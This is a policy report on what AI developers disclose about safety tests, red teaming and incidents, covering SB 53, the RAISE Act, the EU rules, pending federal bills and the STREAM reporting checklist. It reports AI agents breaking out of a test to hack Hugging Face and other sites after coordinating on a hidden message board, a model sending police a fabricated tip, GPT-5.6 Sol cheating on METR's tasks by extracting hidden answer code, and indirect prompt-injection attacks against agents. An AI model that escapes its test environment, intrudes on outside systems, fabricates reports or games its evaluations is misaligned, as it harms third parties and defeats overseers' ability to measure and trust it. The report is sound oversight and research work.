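# What AI developers should disclose about safety tests, red teaming and stolen or leaked models

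## Why AI developers are asked to disclose, and the rules so far

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can write text and code, and developers increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Only a handful of companies train them. California and New York laws identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them.

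Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's outputs become useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and remove the developer's safeguards.

Developers look for dangers in a model in two ways. A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, scored by a stated rule. For example, a developer might have a model attack simulated computer networks and count how many it breaks into. Red teaming is less structured. People or programs act as adversaries and try to make the model or its safeguards fail, for instance by searching for a phrasing that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

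The public learns the results mostly from the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is the company's policy across models on which risks to test for and what to do when a model reaches a limit. Readers can use the system card to check whether the company kept the framework's commitments for a particular model. California law now requires the largest developers to publish a framework. A company may use its system card to make the required disclosures about a new model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

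### The argument for requiring disclosure

The argument runs in four steps:

1. Developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot observe.
2. Outsiders bear part of the harm when the models fail.
3. A developer that discloses while its rivals stay silent pays the cost alone.
4. So voluntary disclosure will fall short of what the public needs.

Few people dispute that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A company sees versions that nobody outside has used, including versions without safeguards, and it sees how its own staff use a model before any release. Governments see some of this too. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often hand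 over models with reduced safeguards for testing. But this access depends on agreements that companies can decline to sign, such as those Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed that spring.

A developer may also hold evidence of an incident without having looked at it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recounts that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026, and that the tip went undetected for 72 days. A duty to report known incidents would not have led to disclosure during those 72 days. Victims also hold some of the evidence, because their server logs record what an agent did there.

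The same author counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The victims include Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Services Australia, whose Medicare portal an agent got into. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time. The damage so far is limited. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the disclosed incidents involved no losses above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. The case for disclosure therefore rests partly on harm that has already happened and partly on fear of much larger harm.

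Lawsuits over harm from AI agents depend on disclosure more than they replace it, because a victim has to find out whose agent it was before suing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would create grounds for suing the developers and operators of agents over hacking incidents.

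The case for disclosure rules depends mostly on the claim about costs. A company that considers only its own interest stays silent whenever a disclosure would cost it more than it gains, even if the total benefit to the company and everyone else would exceed that cost. A rule that binds every rival also lowers the cost, because part of that cost is the business a candid company loses to quieter competitors.

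*B* can be negative, because a detailed account of how a safeguard failed helps future attackers. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact what they publish to protect cybersecurity, public safety and trade secrets.

One recent case gives a sense of how large *c* is in practice. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. Developers also act as though they would rather share the burden. After the hack, OpenAI called for SB 53 to be strengthened, although its leadership had opposed an earlier, stricter California bill. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require all the largest developers to test their models, publish the results and report major incidents.

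This is weaker evidence than it looks. Baker Botts points out that Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on the same subjects, and would let the government block a model only through a federal judge and only for a narrow set of dangers. A company might want that bill because it is tired of being the only one to disclose, or because complying with one moderate federal rule costs less than complying with several strict state ones, and probably for both reasons.

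A standard argument in economics, known as unravelling, suggests why companies might lose by staying silent. If customers know that a company has test results and is withholding them, they will assume the results are poor. The company with the best results therefore publishes, the next best publishes so as not to look like the rest, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Something like this may explain why safety frameworks spread without compulsion. The California legislature recorded in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing them an industry practice. The mechanism depends on outsiders knowing that there is something to withhold. They usually know that a newly released model has been through safety tests, but they have no idea when an agent has misbehaved inside a company's own systems, so the company loses nothing by staying silent about it.

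### How far voluntary disclosure went in 2026

The best reply to the whole argument is that developers disclosed a great deal in 2026 without any legal duty to do so, including the roughly 30 accounts and the details of the Hugging Face hack, the year's best-known incident. OpenAI published its own report on the hack and let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations, who described how around 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and about 700 joined the attack. SB 53 had been in force for months but contributed nothing to this disclosure. Mission Local reports that an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state.

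OpenAI, however, set the limits of the investigation. The investigators could examine only 18 days, June 26 to July 13, although the company acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the failure. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said that the report "did a good job" but left out the company's organizational failures. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to another incident from May, which the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

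The Mitiga co-founder counts more than 80 such events, disclosed or otherwise documented, compared with about 30 that the developers announced. His company sells security services and the counts are his own, so the ratio deserves little weight. The delays he lists are more specific: OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach from May.

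The 2026 disclosures are also hard to call purely voluntary. SB 53 already prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Congress and state officials were asking questions. Companies that expect a rule often act as if it were already in force. Nobody can say what developers would have published without those pressures.

So the fourth step holds in a narrower form. Without a legal duty, developers do publish, sometimes a lot, but they choose the dates, the period under review and the questions that outsiders may ask. A legal duty can take away those choices if it covers the event, but California's did not in July 2026.

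Some people accept all this and still doubt that legislators know enough to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report proposes disclosure as the solution, since it produces evidence for later rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar view and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But disclosure alone does not remove a danger. In November 2026, California's government recommended going further, with safety standards set by the state and the power to order a dangerous model shut down.

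### From the 2023 executive order to SB 53

The first attempt to compel disclosure in the United States was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests and to report who owned and possessed the model weights and how the weights were protected. The information was not for the public. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting a regular duty. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the rule never became final. Federal policy has since relied on companies' voluntary cooperation.

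California's legislature meanwhile passed a more demanding bill. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual third-party audits, and keep the ability to shut their models down. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers the bill addressed were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024.

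Newsom then convened a group of experts, who based their recommendations on the principle "trust, but verify". Wiener used the recommendations to rewrite a smaller bill, as his office describes in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill as SB 53 in September 2025. It kept the earlier bill's transparency requirements but dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement.

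Wiener, since elected to Congress, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. The claim can't be tested, and he is judging his own bill. Calvin's narrower point is easier to accept. He says that with SB 1047 in force, compulsory audits would have been under way or at least in preparation by 2026. Two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the hack that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna's reason was that regulation belongs at the federal level.

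### The rules in December 2026

SB 53 became the model for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. In Europe, the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how providers can meet them.

| Instrument | Legal force | Start date | Overseeing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces |
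| New York RAISE Act | Binding from its start date | January 1, 2027 | DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Annual independent audits begin in 2028 | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Binding | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
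| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act | Published July 2025 | AI Office |
| US federal key practices | Voluntary | October 16, 2026 | No enforcer; centres at NIST and the NSA receive reports |
| Pending federal bills | None yet | None | Commerce Department, under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act |

SB 53 appears unchanged since Newsom signed it. In September 2026 he signed two companion laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* says they set up a framework for independent audits and a state registry of AI auditors. California's government now also wants broader incident reporting, but so far this is only one of the nonbinding recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published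 on November 18.

New York has already opened its reporting portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, according to the National Law Review. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie highlights Illinois's annual compliance audits, which go beyond what SB 53 requires.

The federal key practices, from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, give developers ten recommendations for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. The official title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies ask companies to voluntarily share details of such incidents with the government, and with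 the public where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on July 23, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require incident reports, outside audits and public information about models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that, according to Trahan's office, it would also replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws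 and expand incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The rest are at earlier stages. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would have developers report dangerous capabilities, safety incidents and thefts of model weights to the Commerce Department (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner have introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which three House members from both parties released on November 19. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the three, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,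 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. The president, who in September dismissed the industry's own calls for regulation, remains in office. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

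## What a report of safety test results has to contain

A safety test score means little by itself, so a useful report also covers what the developer concluded from it and what the developer then did.

Suppose a company gives its model a multiple-choice test on troubleshooting virology experiments, and the model answers 55% of the questions correctly. That score is the raw result. The company's interpretation is that the model lacks expert laboratory skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. It then decides to release the model without extra safeguards against biological misuse. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give an example with the same 60% threshold. They reason that such a test is probably much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails it very likely lacks the skill, but a model that passes needs further testing.

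The company can make a mistake at any of these points. It may have tested a version that refuses questions about viruses, so the 55% reflects refusals rather than ignorance. It may have picked the threshold after seeing the score. Or it may have measured a dangerous skill correctly and released the model anyway because it trusted its safeguards too much. A reader told only that the company judged the model safe can't find any of these mistakes, and the 55% alone doesn't show how the company interpreted it.

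McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they set those thresholds before the test. They also want developers to report what evidence would overturn the conclusion, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether there was any notable disagreement.

### The details that make a result interpretable

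STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, is a checklist of 28 items for reporting chemical and biological tests in system cards. Much of it applies equally well to tests of hacking or other skills. The most important details are these:

| Detail | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the company tested the model it released |
| Safeguards on or off | Whether a low score reflects inability or refusal |
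| Tools and effort allowed | Whether better software or more computing would have raised the score |
| Number of attempts and questions | How far luck could have moved the result |
| Scoring rule | What counted as success |
| Human baseline | Whether the score is high compared with people who do such work |
| Uncertainty | Whether a difference between two scores is likely to be real |
| Who ran the test | Whether someone with a stake in the answer chose the conditions |

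The scoring rule alone can hide an improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI gave to two of its models, o1 and the newer o3. OpenAI had the models pick a single correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling.

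Without a human baseline, a strong result can look routine. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did. Readers can still learn far more about the model's danger from it than from a comparison with earlier Gemini models.

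STREAM also calls for a sample question. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but described their content only in general terms. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, and those abilities pose very different levels of danger.

### A simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network for models to attack. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported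 that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the doubling in successes could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. It runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The two ranges overlap heavily, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the counts directly. If both versions had the same success rate, chance would split the nine successes between the two sets of ten attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

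AISI also called the newer version stronger because it was the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. That result alone is weak evidence. If the earlier version had also made ten attempts and failed them all, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in five. The two results together are better evidence of an improvement than either is alone. AISI also has a finer measure that would help. It counts how many of the first simulation's 32 steps a model completes, which distinguishes an attempt that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 3. The April version averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

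The amount of text a model may process per attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt and expected better results with more. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, it allowed only 2.5 million, which it says understates what the models can do. Without that cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate the length of the longest task the models could handle. A reader who saw only the capped results and didn't know about the cap would underestimate the models.

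AISI also described the limits of its April result. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI had told the model to attack and given it network access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Neither post states whether Anthropic's own safeguards were active. Anthropic made the decision about release, so readers need its report as well as AISI's.

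### One model with three time horizons

METR, which later helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, ran into a harder problem in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

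| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of full-time work and more than twenty times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos.

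None of the three rules is clearly right. When a model steals the answer, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's skill. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The best rule also depends on what the reader is worried about. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest research should give more weight to the lower figure, but someone who fears what it might achieve by any available means has reason to count some of the cheating as success. A report that gave only one of these numbers would have hidden how much the result depends on the choice of rule.

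METR considered none of the figures robust, but still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and fell short of the highest danger level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it privately. The published measurement therefore supports the conclusion less than those private scores do.

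The test also shows why a report should say what terms an outside tester worked under, as well as who it was. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version METR calls "railfree", and the model's unedited reasoning. In exchange, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, and that they shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

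METR took some comfort from the cheating, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such conduct, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If future models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. A developer that reports little misbehaviour should therefore also explain how hard it looked for it.

### What the laws require

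SB 53 requires far less than STREAM recommends. Its main disclosure provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, obliges frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report resembles a product label. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of:

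- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- the other steps they took to follow their safety framework

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A developer can leave tests for smaller harms out of the report.

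These provisions mention only one of the eight details in the first table, who ran the test, and they cover it only in part. A company could arguably satisfy the wording by stating that it had tested its model for biological risk, that the results stayed below its threshold and that one outside group took part.

Other provisions add some pressure. Like SB 53, New York's law bans materially false or misleading statements. A score reported without its test conditions can mislead, although the ban exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Large developers must also describe in their safety frameworks their danger thresholds and how they review test results before a release, so readers can compare what a company did with what it had promised. But each developer also decides in its framework when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. This matters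 because a stronger checkpoint can carry the same name as a weaker one, as with the two Mythos Preview versions that AISI tested.

The vagueness is partly deliberate. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote describes a law that relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. It lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Legislators have a good reason to avoid prescribing particular tests. By May 2026 the newest models were close to solving all of the longest tasks in AISI's short suite, and a law that named those tests would already look dated. Requiring companies to report the number of attempts and the scoring rule would be much less likely to date the law, because those details are useful whatever the test is.

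According to the law firm BCLP, companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must give the regulator, the AI Office, a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. The report must contain details of how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, the EU AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with such risks and treats testing as continuing throughout a model's life.

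A report published with a model's release comes too late to address risks from the developer's earlier internal use of the model. California and New York therefore require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. California lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state office must agree to it. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* notes that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Under the default schedule, a model could be used internally for six weeks and then released to the public before the next summary was due.

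Neither statute specifies what the summary must contain beyond the assessment itself. IAPS proposes a common standard for California, New York and the EU that would have companies describe their safeguards and the remaining risks. Outsiders will have trouble judging whether companies follow it. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. New York also exempts them from its public-records law.

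### What audits of published reports found

Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM checklist. For each item, they looked for the best example in any of the reports. Of the 23 items, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. No report included a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

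Individual tests were documented less fully than the best examples suggest. OpenAI's best-documented test fully or partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to it, and another of its tests met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The companies also left out different items. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Much of the shortfall would be easy to fix, because a competitor was already publishing the missing item.

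The three reports came out before STREAM existed, and the auditors who applied the standard had helped write it. To try to limit their influence on the results, they had two people grade most tests independently and invited the companies to object. They chose companies with unusually detailed reports. Some other developers published no report for their leading models, or too little to compare.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to the effects of a model's use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored in the middle. Most companies disclosed plenty of test results but too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training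 data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't rule out that a model had already seen the answers.

The drop from 58 to 41 overstates the change over the year because Wan and colleagues revised the indicators, added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies. Still, most of the companies they had scored in 2024 lost points (Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14), and some had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in 2025, and adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, a category that includes fairness and privacy.

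*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), the largest audit, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. This standard is strict, since a single gap counts as a failure, and the collection includes ordinary mathematics and coding tests. The comparison between developers and outside evaluators is more informative about safety reporting. Where both had reported on the same model and test, outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the relevant fields and developers filled in none.

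Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had published a result for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Different test settings can produce such gaps without anyone cheating, but unless organizations publish their settings, readers can't tell whether someone chose them to raise a score.

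Documentation is often thinnest for models whose weights are released, where it is needed most. Other companies build on these models and can't easily ask the original developer how it tested them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety sections that warn of possible harmful content without explaining how anyone tested for it or when the safeguards fail. How often a card mentions safety depends more on who made the model than on how many people use it. For example, Meta's and Google's cards use more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen. Counting words doesn't measure the quality of the testing, so this is only weak evidence about which company's models are safer.

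Reed et al. and Wan et al. published their audits before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Reuel et al. did not set out to measure compliance with it, so these audits can't show whether the law has improved reporting by the largest developers.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 was more about a developer's decision to release a model than about a test score. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The framework requires models with that rating to have special safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and concealment of abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these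 safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken state law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests, which measure something related because no direct test exists, and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify it.

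Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified it before the release. This criticism is fair because a company that explains its rule in the same document that reports the test results can choose the reading that suits those results. SB 53 makes the process more open by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

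The group also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led world rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol four months later supports the company's claim that autonomy is hard to measure, but that difficulty also makes it hard to be confident that a model lacks autonomy. A framework whose safeguards depend on something this hard to measure should state in advance what the company will do when the tests are inconclusive.

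Whether OpenAI broke the law depends mainly on what its framework required. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect what the company said about its compliance, but the duty to follow the framework is separate. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Outsiders could challenge the decision only because OpenAI had published the risk rating, the framework and its reason for omitting the safeguards. If OpenAI had published only a table of scores, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence. Unless the law requires developers to explain such decisions, candid developers will attract more accusations than secretive ones.

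### Whether the details help attackers

Developers have a serious reason to withhold some of this information. The prompts and tools that got the best performance out of a model on a bioweapons test could help someone misuse it. A sample question may name a pathogen and a technique. McCaslin and colleagues warn that publication can also alert attackers to a possibility they hadn't considered. Even AISI's remark that Mythos Preview performs better with a larger token budget is useful to an attacker who can afford one.

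Most of the details on the list carry much less risk. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a developer made ten attempts, that the interval was wide or that an outside group ran the test. The risk comes mainly from sample questions and methods for drawing out a model's best performance, two of the items that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three reports. Caution may justify some of these omissions, but developers can often publish a redacted version. McCaslin and colleagues show a sample question with the pathogen and the laboratory steps blacked out, and a reader can still see how complex the task is. Publishing a single question also does little to spoil a private test for future models.

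One proposal is for the developer to give details that must stay secret to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of information for outside evaluators. A middle level covers methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. The fullest level adds complete internal test reports, red teaming transcripts and analyses of how well the safeguards work. Companies could redact sensitive material that isn't central to the results and restrict who sees the riskiest reports.

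This answers most of the objection, but the state laws don't require it. New York allows the same redactions as SB 53. Both states require the developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and to keep the full text for five years. Neither requires an outsider to read the full text before publication. STREAM is stricter, because it gives credit for an omitted detail only if an independent party has seen the material and vouches for it.

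Readers can rely on that statement only as far as the evaluator is free to disagree. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, and another developer might use such a right. An agreement could instead let the developer remove confidential facts but not block the evaluator's overall conclusion. Readers would then at least learn if the evaluator had seen the evidence and was not convinced.

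## What to disclose about red teaming

A safety evaluation ends when the model has answered the last question, but red teaming has no set end, because testers look for failures that nobody has listed in advance and they can always try something else. Red teaming was already common in the military and in computer security when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on the dangers of AI, suggested using it on AI systems.

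When red teamers succeed, they prove that the model can fail. But if a developer reports only that its red team found no serious way around the safeguards, readers can't tell whether the model is robust or the testers were too few, too rushed or too inexperienced.

Suppose the company instead reported that twelve contractors, four of them virologists, spent 600 hours attacking the release version with every safeguard on. The company paid a bonus for each success, and the work stopped on a date set in advance. The testers found three ways to get partial help with a weapon. The company fixed two of them, and when the same testers tried again for 50 hours, they got past one of the fixes. This account makes the company look worse, but it lets readers judge how hard the testers tried and what remains unfixed.

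### The details worth reporting

A useful description of red teaming covers:

- who the attackers were, how many took part, what expertise they had and how the company vetted them
- how many hours they spent
- which version of the model they attacked and how much they could see of its workings
- what they earned for a success
- which safeguards were on
- why they stopped
- what counted as a success, how many distinct flaws they found and how serious those were
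- what the company fixed, and what happened when testers attacked the fixes

Expertise matters because a few people can find most of the important flaws. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the testing company Gray Swan. The 464 participants used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in emails, web pages and other material that an AI agent would read. They tried to make the agent harm its user without revealing this in its final answer. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and tasks. Four of these groups were each written entirely by one participant, and without those four people the models might have looked safer.

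Testers can also be a risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic admitted about 50,000 contractors had used its models without these filters. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job through one of them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. A company that discloses only the number of testers would leave all of this out.

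Developers should disclose what access red teamers had, because it affects how much a result shows. Anthropic gave red teamers from the US and UK governments the scores of its classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, so the testers could see how close each attack had come to succeeding. If testers with this help still find nothing, that is much better evidence of safety than a failed attempt from outside. If they succeed, the result may overstate how easily an ordinary attacker could do the same. Developers should also disclose which version was tested. In a 2025 document, Anthropic reported evidence from red teaming earlier versions of its classifiers separately from tests of the versions it was about to release.

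The number of successful attacks depends on how hard the task was and what the organizers paid for. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a 2025 contest in which about 98% of the 217 active participants solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one. Paying for every success encourages people to repeat an easy attack, while a large prize for one powerful attack encourages them to keep searching.

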